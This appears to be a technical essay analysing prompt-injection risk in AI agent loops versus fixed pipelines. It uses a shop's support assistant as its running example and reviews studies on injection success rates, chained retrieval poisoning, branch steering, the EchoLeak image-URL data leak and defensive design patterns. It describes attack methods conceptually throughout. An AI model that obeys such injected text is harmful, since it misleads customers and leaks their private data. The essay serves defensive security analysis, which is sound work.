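| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 24–32% |

Instructions hidden in retrieved documents, the route the hostile review takes, had the highest success rate, at 48%. Attacks through tool outputs also succeeded more often than attacks through messages between agents. This suggests that models do not always give more weight to text from other agents, although the attacks differed in more than their entry point.

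These rates are probably higher than a typical system would show. Paul and Nandy tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and reported only the highest rate for each attack. If all three models had a true rate of 30% and each was tested 50 times, the highest of the three measured rates would average about 35%. Reporting only the highest rate also hides any differences between the models. The researchers also rewrote inputs that failed in early rounds until they were better at getting past the agents' instructions. This imitates a determined attacker reasonably well, but it makes the rates a poor estimate for someone who posts only one review.

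The paper reports that four of the six agents (67%) were vulnerable. Those four are the only agents listed as specific targets in its attacks. Two attacks could target any agent, but the paper gives no separate results for the compliance and output agents, so the figure doesn't show that those two were safe. The orchestrator is a target in nine of the 14 attacks, not eight as the text states.

Paul and Nandy then added four defences: signatures on messages, filters between agents, tool permissions for each role, and monitoring for unusual communication. They report that together these reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, but the rates they give for the four attack categories average 3.2% when weighted by the number of attacks in each. They used a fixed set of inputs refined against the agents' original instructions, not the new defences, and they acknowledge that an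 attacker who adapts may do better.

The hardest result to explain is that, with signatures and a record of each message's origin, the success rate of attacks through messages between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%. The paper's explanation is that an attacker cannot forge a signature by injecting instructions. But in one of these attacks, a misled agent puts the hostile instruction into its own output, and the system would sign that output like any other. In the support pipeline, a signature on step 3's reply would prove that step 3 wrote the reply, but the phone number in it could still have come from the review.

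## How exposure differs between an agent loop and a fixed sequence

In the support pipeline, a model reads the hostile review once and can then only write a reply. If the shop used its agent with four tools instead, the agent would read the same review and immediately choose whether to send a message, issue a voucher or do another lookup.

Each action can also bring in more untrusted text. If the agent searches the reviews again, it writes the new query with the first review in its context, so the attacker can influence what the agent reads next. If the shop's agent is allowed six tool calls, a review in the first result can influence up to six later model calls, unless the software removes the review from the context.

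### The repeated-exposure formula

Let q be the probability that the model follows a hostile text on one reading, and k the number of such readings. If the readings are independent, the probability that the model follows at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

With q = 5% and six readings, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%, compared with 5% for a pipeline that reads one hostile text once. When q is very small, the risk after k readings is roughly kq, so a q of 0.2% gives a risk of about 1.2% after six readings.

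Real readings are not independent, because the same model does every reading and the texts may be similar. If 5% of hostile reviews fool the model every time and the other 95% never do, six readings of one review carry the same 5% risk as a single reading. The formula can be checked against data from the security company Gray Swan, which measured success rates for single and repeated attacks on several models. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others are from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

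| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk in every row, and rounding alone does not explain the gaps. But the results come from repeated attempts, not successive readings within one run. Within a run, one text can also prepare the model for the next. If two texts work only in combination, testing them separately would give each a q of zero, and the formula would wrongly predict no risk.

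Readings also differ in how dangerous they are. The shop's order records contain nothing that the attacker wrote, so reading them adds no risk from him. The setting matters too. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A more general version of the formula allows for such differences:

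1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − qₖ),

where qᵢ is the chance that reading i succeeds if all the earlier ones failed. This version is exact, but it requires a separate measurement for every position. It also counts every success equally, although an instruction that triggers a voucher does more harm than one that triggers a useless search.

### Early and late tool results

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* measured how often injected instructions succeeded at different positions in a sequence of tool calls. The study gave ReAct agents, which reason before each tool call, 20 tasks involving calendars, email, files, access permissions and deletions. Each task was designed around a sequence of three tools. The study placed a hostile instruction in one tool's result and counted the attack as successful if the attacker's target, such as an email address, appeared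 in the arguments of a call that could take the harmful action. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with 20 trials per position.

| Position of the hostile result | Trials in which the agent got that far | Trials in which it followed the instruction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Much of the drop comes from runs that ended before the agent reached the hostile text, but the rate also fell among runs that did reach it, from 67% at position 1 to 57% at position 2 and 29% at position 3. The paper's suggestion that earlier harmless results may keep the model focused on its task is plausible, but seven trials per position are too few to rule out chance, and in one of the two successful attacks at position 3 the agent had called the poisoned tool first. The zero rates at positions 4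 and 5 mean little because no task needed more than three tools.

If the attacker controlled all three results, the general formula would give 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 71%. The paper's estimate is 75%, because 15 of the 20 tasks failed at at least one position. Nobody ran that attack, but both estimates suggest that in tasks this short, most of the risk comes from the first reading.

The study also varied how the instruction was presented, always placing it in the first result. A plain request succeeded in 25% of trials, an appeal to the user's benefit in 55%, an official order in 60% and a change of the model's role in 75%. The paper reports no statistically significant difference, but it compared the other versions only with the official order. Applying the same test to the plain request and the role change gives p ≈ 0.004, so presentation probably affects the success rate.

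A limit on the number of turns had almost no effect on how often attacks succeeded. With limits of three, five and seven turns, attacks at the first position succeeded in 60%, 60% and 65% of trials, and the rates at the second and third positions were the same under every limit. A summary figure in the paper gives 10% for the limit of three, which contradicts its detailed results. Most runs ended within three calls anyway, so a limit could still help with longer tasks.

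Claude Haiku 4.5, which followed none of the instructions, made no tool calls at all in 54 of its 120 trials.

### Poisoning a sequence of searches

More searching can also protect an agent, because it can look for better documents if one seems suspicious. *KidnapRAG* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this ability. The attacker can only publish documents and observe what the system shows its users. One planted document matches the agent's original search and steers the agent towards a new search, which leads to further planted documents. The last of these supplies the attacker's answer.

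Choi and colleagues tested the attack on two agent frameworks, each with two open-weight models, using three sets of questions that require several facts. The attacker's answer appeared in 23% to 78% of responses. With Llama 3.3 70B on the HotpotQA questions, the share of responses containing the correct answer fell from 75% to 20%. PoisonedRAG, the earlier corpus-poisoning attack aimed mainly at single retrievals, succeeded at most 10% of the time against the same agents.

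The study did not include a pipeline that retrieves only once. Its closest comparison is a version of the attack that merged the planted documents into one.

| Agent framework and model | Questions | Success with a chain of documents | Success with one merged document |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 39% | 12% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | MuSiQue | 66% | 41% |
| ReAct, Qwen2.5-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 54% | 22% |
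| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | HotpotQA | 51% | 6% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | MuSiQue | 57% | 25% |
| WebThinker, QwQ-32B | 2WikiMultihopQA | 46% | 8% |

Much of the attack's success thus came from spreading the same content over several searches. The support pipeline would stop such a chain after the first document, because step 3 cannot request another search. But the table doesn't show how well the merged document would work against a single-retrieval pipeline. Such a pipeline might be more vulnerable to it than the agents were, because they could still search again after reading it.

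The chain could also reduce accuracy without delivering the attacker's answer. Without the last document in the chain, the ReAct agent with Qwen2.5-32B answered only 24% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 68% when there was no attack.

These rates are for an attacker with several advantages. The researchers wrote five documents for each search query they saw the agent make, and assumed the search system would index them. When they could not see the agent's queries or reasoning, the attack's success rate on WebThinker ranged from 23% to 38%, compared with 23% to 57% when they could. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be harder to divert.

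### Fixed attacks on current models

How often current models follow embedded instructions depends heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to the model. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed attacks in early benchmarks, which researchers wrote in advance and ran unchanged, had stopped working on the best models by mid-2025. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that attacks optimised on small open-weight models did not transfer to GPT-5, while attacks optimised against GPT-5 itself succeeded about 5% of the time.

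Fixed attacks still work in some settings. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested 169 of them against OpenClaw, an agent with access to real email, chat, files and a small cryptocurrency wallet. Success rates for five models released in 2026 ranged from 10.7% to 29.6%. All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model. Excluding those attacks, the success rate was about 2% for the most resistant model (3 of 154) and about 23% for the least resistant.

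*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested a case more similar to step 3 of the support pipeline, which writes text and has no tools. It had models write compliance documents from source material that contained injections. The attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% on GPT-4o and more than 83% on three small open-weight models. A model that can take no actions may therefore still write what an attacker wants. For Claude Sonnet 5, four types of attack succeeded at most 5% of the time, so at least one other type must have succeeded much more often.

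### Repeated and adaptive attacks

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models and could revise their attacks after seeing the responses. An attack usually counted as a success only if it triggered a harmful action and left no sign of it in the final response. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants submitted only about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded, so the rate depends greatly on what counts as an attempt. Participants knew the exact action they had to trigger and could see the conversation leading up to it, which real attackers often can't.

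Results for newer models vary widely. Schneier quotes attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Opus 5.5 says it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* cites a later Gray Swan comparison, also based on 15 attacks, in which the rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The choice of model can change the risk far more than a few extra readings would.

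An attacker who adapts to the model can succeed more often than these benchmark figures suggest. Claude Opus 4.8 followed 0.5% of single attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark, but VentureBeat reports 7.03% for an adaptive attacker in a coding environment, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The environments differed, so adaptation may explain only part of this gap. OpenAI used a model trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives success rates of 2.94% to 3.77% for instructions hidden in content that GPT-5.6 models processed. The rate for direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol was about 0.05%.

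At the other extreme, Anthropic reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If those scenarios were a random sample, a true attack success rate of up to about 2% would still be compatible with that result. The scenarios also can't include attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Kurakin and colleagues used a group of AI agents to search for such attacks. The agents proposed hostile texts, saw how the target responded and shared notes. In 100 scenarios, the researchers placed the hostile text in the last tool result and scored only the target's next turn. Unlike step 3, an agent in this situation can call a tool immediately after reading untrusted text.

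In each scenario, the attacker tried to make the model issue a tool call that was unrelated to the user's request and often harmless. The test therefore measured whether models ignore embedded instructions, not whether they recognise harm, and a successful attack may not translate into a harmful action. The researchers also turned off the defences that normally surround Gemini models. Still, the strongest attackers could reliably mislead models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks, and every target became less resistant as the attackers became more capable. A low attack success rate today may therefore rise as attackers improve, even if the model stays the same.

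### Comparing the two designs directly

None of these studies kept the model, tools and tasks the same and varied only whether the system used a loop or a fixed graph. Such an experiment would have to score each goal separately. In the shop's case, both designs can put a false phone number in a reply, so their success rates for that goal are comparable. Only the agent can issue a voucher, so the pipeline's rate for that goal is zero by design. Averaging the rates would make the result depend on how many goals of each kind the researchers chose.

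The depth study and KidnapRAG tested only agents, so they can't replace this experiment. They show that an agent's risk depends on which texts it reaches, and that an attacker can use one search to influence the next. They don't show how much safer a fixed pipeline would be against an attack that both designs allow. PoisonedRAG's low success rates suggest that an agent could be safer than a fixed pipeline against a single false document, because it can search again.

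## What an attacker can still do when the steps are fixed

A fixed graph doesn't make a model less likely to follow a hostile instruction, but it limits what happens when the model does. The pipeline runs no action outside the graph, whatever the models write. Suppose the attacker's review lets him choose every word of step 3's output in the support pipeline. The pipeline still sends one message to the customer who asked, and then stops.

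This guarantee holds only if the code in step 4 treats the reply as text to deliver and never as a command to run. It also covers only a single run. *The Promptware Kill Chain* describes injected text that stays in an application's context and takes effect later, once some condition holds. The support pipeline keeps nothing between runs. But if the shop saved each reply in the customer's file and showed the file to step 1 next time, the attacker's words could reach step 1, which no review reaches today.

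An attacker who can't change the steps has to misuse what the pipeline already does. McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, calls this "capability abuse" and distinguishes it from getting a model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, a support assistant is supposed to give out phone numbers, so its safety training is unlikely to stop it from giving out a wrong one.

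### False replies and altered arguments

The simplest remaining attack is to put false information in the reply. Step 3 presents the attacker's phone number as the shop's repair line, step 4 sends it, and every step has run as the programmer intended. The customer has good reason to believe the message because it comes from the shop. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) points out the same danger in assistants that send email, since a phishing link from a genuine account passes the usual checks for forged senders.

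The reply is one argument of the send action, and the attacker may be able to alter others too. In the support pipeline, code takes the recipient from the customer's session, so no review can change it. If step 3 wrote the recipient's address instead, a review could redirect the message. If step 3 proposed the amount of a voucher, a review could turn €5 into €500. Code could cap the amount at €20 to limit the loss per voucher, but it couldn't determine whether the customer deserved one.

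### Steering a permitted branch

Branch steering is a data-flow attack that makes the pipeline take a permitted branch the attacker prefers. In the variant with vouchers, code issues a voucher if step 3 returns yes when asked whether the complaint is justified. Suppose a competitor posts a review claiming that the shop has admitted a fault in every machine of a certain model. A customer then complains that her machine of that model is noisy, step 3 returns yes, and she gets a voucher. The review contains no instruction, so a filter that looks for commands would not flag it.

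Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, a paper on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. In their design, a planning model that never sees the screen writes a complete program in advance, with branches for the situations it can foresee. A quarantined model, which may read untrusted text but has no tools, looks at the screen and answers questions such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Code uses the answers to choose the branch, but nothing on the screen can add an action to the program.

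The planner gets no feedback while its plan runs, so the plan has to cover many possible situations. Plans had 39.7 branches on average, and roughly half of their steps were fallbacks that went unused in a given run. These fallbacks are useful. Plans written with a generic prompt averaged 11.3 branches and solved 18.3% of 60 tasks within three attempts, while plans written with prompts that asked for more observation and checking solved 58.3%. But an attacker can activate any fallback just by making the quarantined model report the situation that triggers it.

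Foerster and colleagues tested two such attacks on browser tasks. They assumed the attacker could place content such as advertisements on web pages, knew the task and the tools, and could roughly predict the plan. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. Web plans routinely include dismissing these notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. In the other attack, small changes to an advertisement's pixels made the quarantined model give plausible but false answers about where to click.

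They also tried two defences based on redundancy. The first compared the model's answer with the page's underlying code. It caught the false notice in static advertisements, which the code labelled as advertising, but failed with a more flexible format that let the attacker replace the label. The second used other models to check the answer, but they had difficulty catching false notices without also blocking legitimate pages. The pixel attack got past these models even at settings that favoured security and produced many false alarms. This check also raised token use to between 1.88 and 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

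The paper's main text gives no overall success rate for either attack. The tests therefore show that an attacker can steer which branch a pipeline takes, and that redundancy doesn't reliably prevent this, but not how often the attacks would work.

### Control-flow and data-flow integrity

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) provides success rates and separates two security properties. A system has control-flow integrity if every action it takes belongs to the authorised plan. It has data-flow integrity if untrusted data can neither influence which permitted branch runs nor set the security-critical arguments of an action. The voucher attack preserves control-flow integrity but violates data-flow integrity.

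Their benchmark, STEER-Bench, has 101 tasks in areas such as bank transfers, warehouse logistics and medical dosages. The table compares an ordinary agent loop with the planner-and-reader design of Foerster and colleagues. Both used the small model UI-TARS-1.5-7B to read the screen, and GPT-5 wrote the plans for the planner-and-reader design.

| What the attack does | Agent loop | Planner and reader |
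|---|---|---|
| Changes a value in a permitted request | 96% | 96% |
| Redirects a permitted action to another destination | 92% | 88% |
| Moves an operation between a website and a tool | 100% | 89% |
| Supplies a required value from an untrusted source | 100% | 100% |
| Adds an action outside the plan | 89% | 89% |
| Uses a permission left over from an earlier branch | 40% | 40% |
| Breaks a limit inside nested branches | 100% | 100% |

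The reported averages are 94.4% for the agent loop and 89.5% for the planner and reader. They appear to weight each attack type by its full number of attacks, 179 in all, although only 74 could run on these two systems. Most of the attacks in the table change values or destinations, so the averages don't measure the choice of branch alone.

The 89% for actions outside the plan is surprising because a fixed plan should make it zero. The same planner-and-reader design blocked all 51 injections from another benchmark, OS-Harm. One possible explanation is that a click can do almost anything. If the plan permits a click and the quarantined model decides where it lands, the click may delete a file while still technically following the plan. The guarantee is useful only if each permitted action has a definite effect, as "send this text to this customer" does.

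Zingrillo and colleagues' own system, COBRA, sets limits for every branch before the agent sees any untrusted content. The limits cover which sites the agent may contact, which operations it may perform there and which values it may use. Code then checks each outgoing request against the current branch's limits. None of the benchmark's 199 attacks succeeded against COBRA, and on tasks without an attack it succeeded 97% as often as the planner-and-reader design. But COBRA is still restrictive. On a separate set of 361 desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA and 51.0% in an ordinary agent loop.

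COBRA enforces less than the definition of data-flow integrity requires. An attacker's value can still determine which branch runs if it satisfies the limits, and the benchmark counts an attack as successful only if the harmful action breaks those limits. Suppose a plan buys an item if its price is at most $50, and the checkout request contains only the item's number. The price then has to come from the screen, where an advertisement or a review could display a false one. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge that COBRA cannot reliably limit the total in this case. It also cannot check the meaning of free text, such as whether a comment sent to a permitted address is offensive.

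The limits must also be detailed enough to prevent misuse of permitted sites. In one test, COBRA had information about which sites the agent could contact but not which operations the user's task required there. All 14 attacks that misused a permitted site succeeded. None succeeded when COBRA had approved descriptions of each site's operations.

### From forty branches to one

A short pipeline has far fewer branches for an attacker to steer. The basic support pipeline has one branch, which a review cannot influence, and the variant with vouchers adds one that a review can influence. AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with text-based tools, falls in between. Foerster and colleagues found an average of 3.7 branches in plans for its tasks, and 79.4% of these branches handled cases that the planner could list in advance, without a model checking anything during the run.

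The voucher action also has a clear effect, unlike a click at certain coordinates, so the programmer can fix the amount and recipient and limit each customer to one voucher a year.

The short pipeline is easier to attack in two other respects. First, its graph is the same for every customer, so the shop's attacker can learn how it works by posing as a customer, complaining about different products and seeing when he gets a voucher. By contrast, Foerster and colleagues had to assume that their attacker could predict a plan written for a particular task, and Zingrillo and colleagues assumed that theirs could not adapt to the plan at all.

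An attack on the voucher branch also needs only one false answer. Foerster and colleagues note that an attack becomes harder as it requires more coordinated false answers. If an attacker has an independent 50% chance of getting each false answer, an attack that needs three succeeds 12.5% of the time, while the voucher attack succeeds half the time.

The 89.5% is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to the shop, because it comes from tasks built to contain a harmful option and from a small model that reads screens. The chance that step 3 wrongly answers yes depends on the model and the review, and the shop would have to measure it. But in the shop too, a fixed plan offers no protection at a branch whose condition comes from a model that has read the attacker's text. If that branch leads to a payment, it can matter more than forty harmless ones.

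### Private data in an output: EchoLeak

The attacker may also try to get private data into an output that leaves the system, and Microsoft lists several ways this can happen. A model can write a link or an image whose web address contains the data, which reaches the attacker's server when the user clicks the link or the browser automatically loads the image. A system with tools may write the data somewhere public. Even the choice to use a tool can reveal one yes or no to someone who can observe it. At that rate, a four-digit code would take 14 observed choices, since 2¹⁴ is the first power of two above 10,000.

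EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, is a real case of the image route. Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. Aim Labs, then the research department of Aim Security, discovered the flaw and described it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions that looked ordinary but had a hidden aim. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related topic, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. The model followed the instructions and wrote an answer containing an image whose address included sensitive information. The employee's browser then loaded the image, which sent the information to the attacker.

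Aim Labs' short summary of the flaw, *EchoLeak*, states that anything in the model's context could have leaked, including earlier conversation and retrieved documents. The employee had to ask a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, but she didn't have to open it or click on anything. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

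The attack got past four safeguards: a classifier for injected instructions, the removal of external links, a list of sites from which the browser could load images, and references that would have shown the email as a source. The link removal and the list of sites were fixed rules that didn't depend on a model's judgment, but a fixed rule protects only against the cases it covers. The attack used link formats that the first rule missed and a permitted site that would pass a request on to the attacker.

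According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised the fix in May. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), followed on 11 June. It lists two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It also includes an assessment from that month that found no exploitation. Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected.

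Some of the discoverers' claims need qualifying. Ravia says the attack completely compromised Copilot's "data integrity", but under both scores its effect is high on confidentiality and low or nonexistent on integrity. He also says that, as far as Aim Labs knew, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Yet Aim Labs' summary mentions that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, which would have kept the hostile text out of the model's context.

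EchoLeak only required the pipeline to retrieve text, generate an answer and display it. The data left through the user's browser, which a programmer might omit from a diagram of the pipeline. Willison (2025) says that similar leaks had already appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to a combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out.

The support pipeline largely avoids this combination because the reviews and the order record never appear together in step 3's context. If the chat window displays images, a hostile review could still leak the customer's message. The shop might add a route that fetches both sources to answer questions such as whether a filter fits a machine the customer bought. Her order record would then be in the same context as the reviews, even though the pipeline couldn't take any new kind of action.

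### Making a step fail

An attacker who can't get the output he wants may still be able to stop the pipeline from producing a useful one. McHugh counts flooding a model's context with text as a form of denial of service. In the support pipeline, a very long review could leave no room in the context for the repair page, or several planted reviews could push that page out of the search results. The attacker could also try to make step 3 return something other than the yes or no that the code expects.

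What happens next depends on the error-handling code, which is also part of the graph. If the shop issues an apology voucher whenever the assistant fails, the attacker can cause failures to get vouchers issued. If the pipeline instead passes failed requests to an employee, causing failures creates extra work for the staff but produces no vouchers. Defences can introduce the same problem. Foerster and colleagues' redundancy checks stop the run when they detect an attack, so an attacker who only wants to block the task can trigger them deliberately.

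### Listing the untrusted influences on each action

To judge a graph, list every action it permits and ask which untrusted text can affect the action's arguments or the branch leading to it. An influence may pass through several steps. For a step s, let U(s) be the set of untrusted texts that can affect its output. This set contains every untrusted text that s reads directly, together with U(r) for every step r whose output s reads. For an action a, the set is

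U(a) = ⋃ U(s),

where the union covers every step s that supplies one of the action's arguments or helps choose a branch leading to it. For the variant with vouchers, where code sets the amount and the recipient, the list looks like this.

| Action | Untrusted text that can affect its arguments | Untrusted text that can affect the branch | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up reviews or an order record | None | None | None from a review |
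| Send the reply | Reviews | None | False information from the shop |
| Issue a voucher | None | Reviews | Unjustified vouchers |
| Load an image in the customer's browser | Reviews | Reviews | A leak of her message |

The last row belongs in the list even though the shop's code doesn't load the image. For any action that sends something out, the shop should also note which private data the steps leading up to it can read. On the route that fetches both sources, the worst result in that row would include her order record.

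The list depends on who counts as untrusted. If a customer pastes in an email from a stranger, that email can affect every row, because step 1 reads it too. For the voucher decision, the shop should also treat the customer's own message as untrusted, since she benefits from a yes and may write whatever will get one.

An entry means that the text could have an effect, however unlikely. The list also doesn't show how much information can pass between steps. For example, a yes-or-no answer can trigger a voucher but can't carry a phone number. Tracking each value with labels during a run can be more precise. But the list does show where changing the graph would help. If a separate model call judged the complaint using only the customer's message and her order record, the reviews would no longer appear in the voucher's row. Plan-then-execute designs apply the same idea to the whole sequence by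 choosing the actions before any untrusted text arrives.

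## Arranging steps so that untrusted text cannot choose actions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) generalize this idea in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once a model has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions", which they define as actions that harm the system or its environment. At a minimum, the model must have no tool that could leak private data or change anything important. Its output should also do no harm later, for instance through a link that carries private data or an instruction that misleads another model.

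The principle does not depend on the model recognising an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current models can reliably guarantee safety, so they ask which narrower agents could be both useful and safe. They describe six patterns and apply them on paper to ten example applications. Four, covered in this section, control what a model has read when it chooses an action or writes a reply. The other two, map-reduce and dual-model, limit what a model can pass on after reading untrusted text.

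### Action-selector

In the action-selector pattern, a model translates a request into one or more actions from a fixed list. The results of those actions never return to the model, so its only inputs are the user's message and the list.

The shop could apply the pattern by deleting step 3. Step 1 would read the customer's message and choose an action from a fixed list, such as sending her a link to her last order or to the repair page, and code would carry it out. The hostile review could not influence the assistant, because no model would read it. The customer's message, or a hostile email pasted into it, could still cause the model to choose the wrong action, but only one on the list. If the model also fills in part of an action, such as a search term, the message can affect that too.

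With this design, the assistant can no longer explain, compare or summarize anything. A customer who asks whether a filter fits her machine gets a product page and has to work out the answer herself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a version for a furniture shop in which code runs a request only if it resembles one on an approved list. Such a system will refuse reasonable requests that don't resemble any on the list.

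They also assume that the furniture shop's assistant doesn't retrieve product reviews, which makes the customer's message the main risk. The support pipeline does retrieve reviews, so it needs protection from both the reviews and the customer's message.

### Plan-then-execute

In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any tool results, so the results cannot affect which actions it chooses. It plans from the user's request and the available tools. During execution, it reads the results and fills in whatever the plan left blank.

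Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read today's calendar and then email the boss's address, with the body left blank. An attacker who has added an entry to the calendar cannot add a third action or change the recipient. But the model writes the body after reading the entry, so the attacker can change all of it.

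An attacker may also be able to misuse the actions that the plan permits. If a file assistant's plan allows it to find and move files, an injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. The protection therefore depends on how many details the plan fixes. The pattern also does not protect against hostile text in the user's request, because the planner reads that text before it writes the plan.

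In the voucher variant of the support pipeline, a planner could read the customer's complaint and decide whether to issue a voucher before any reviews arrive. The reviews could then affect the reply but not the voucher. However, the shop could no longer use reviews to confirm that a product has a known fault, and a customer who lies convincingly would still get a voucher. If the plan made the voucher depend on the reviews, the attacker could again influence whether it is issued.

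An assistant whose list of actions is fixed in advance cannot do any task in which the result of one action has to determine the next. For example, it cannot open an email and then carry out whatever requests it finds there.

Software also has to enforce the plan. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) notes that anything from a simple loop in code to a full agent can execute the steps. An agent that has every tool can depart from the plan, so the paper recommends giving it only the tool that the current step needs. If that tool is a calculator, an instruction that arrives during the step cannot make the agent send an email.

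*PlanGuard* (2026) keeps the ordinary agent but checks its actions against those proposed by a separate planner, which sees only the user's instruction and the tool definitions. It blocks any tool that the planner did not propose. If the tool matches but the arguments differ, it also checks the agent's intent, because harmless differences in wording are common. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) restricts the tools and sensitive arguments for each task without fixing the order of steps. It reports that no attacks succeeded when the restrictions for each task were correct.

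### A proof about when to remove tools

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish when removing tools prevents leaks. It defines an agent as secure if an attacker can learn nothing from it that he could not also learn from a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same controls but whose model never obeys untrusted text. For example, if the user has told an assistant to share her calendar with anyone who requests a meeting, sharing it does not count as a leak.

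The main theorem covers agents that, when they first read untrusted text, permanently lose every tool an injected instruction could call. Under its assumptions, every fixed plan is secure in this sense.

Suppose an agent reads a stranger's email, then reads a secret, and then loses its sending tool. An instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret before the tool is removed. If the agent loses the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret, the secret is safe, but the instruction could already have made the agent send private data left in memory from an earlier session. Only removing the tool before the agent reads the email prevents both leaks.

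The theorem assumes that each injected instruction triggers a single call, and that neither the secrets nor whether earlier calls were allowed affects when the model obeys. It also assumes that the attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It doesn't cover injections that change a value the plan later sends, or harmful actions that leak nothing. Dongol points out that an agent that can do nothing is trivially secure, so usefulness needs a separate test.

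The model in step 3 of the support pipeline has no tools, so the pipeline already follows the theorem's main rule. But the theorem does not protect against the false repair number, because that number leaks no information.

### Code-then-execute

In the code-then-execute pattern, the model writes a program instead of a list of actions. The program can contain loops, conditions and variables, and it can call quarantined models. Ordinary software runs the program, and the model that wrote it never sees the data the program processes. Foerster and colleagues' planner also follows this pattern.

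This could handle the filter question, which the support pipeline cannot. A model could write a program that finds the machine in the customer's order record, fetches the filter's product page and asks a model without tools whether the filter fits the machine. Code would then send one of three prepared replies: yes, no, or a suggestion to ask the staff. Hostile text on the product page could cause the wrong reply, but it couldn't add a step that issues a voucher.

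An engineer can also inspect the program before it processes any untrusted data. CaMeL, a system that uses this pattern, adds labels and policies to control where values may go.

In some cases, no model needs to read the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a database assistant in which a model writes both a query and the code to analyse the results. Because no model reads the results, hostile text in the database can't influence one, but the assistant also can't judge whether the results answer the user's question. The code should still run in a sandbox, because the user's request could lead the model to write something harmful.

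Like a frozen list, a program can't take on new tasks that come up while it runs. It can handle a wider range of results than the list can, but only those its author anticipated.

### Context-minimization

In the context-minimization pattern, a first model turns the user's message into a request, such as a database query. The software then removes the message, so the model that writes the reply sees only the request and its results. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a huge discount. The software removes the instruction to offer the discount before the model writes the quote.

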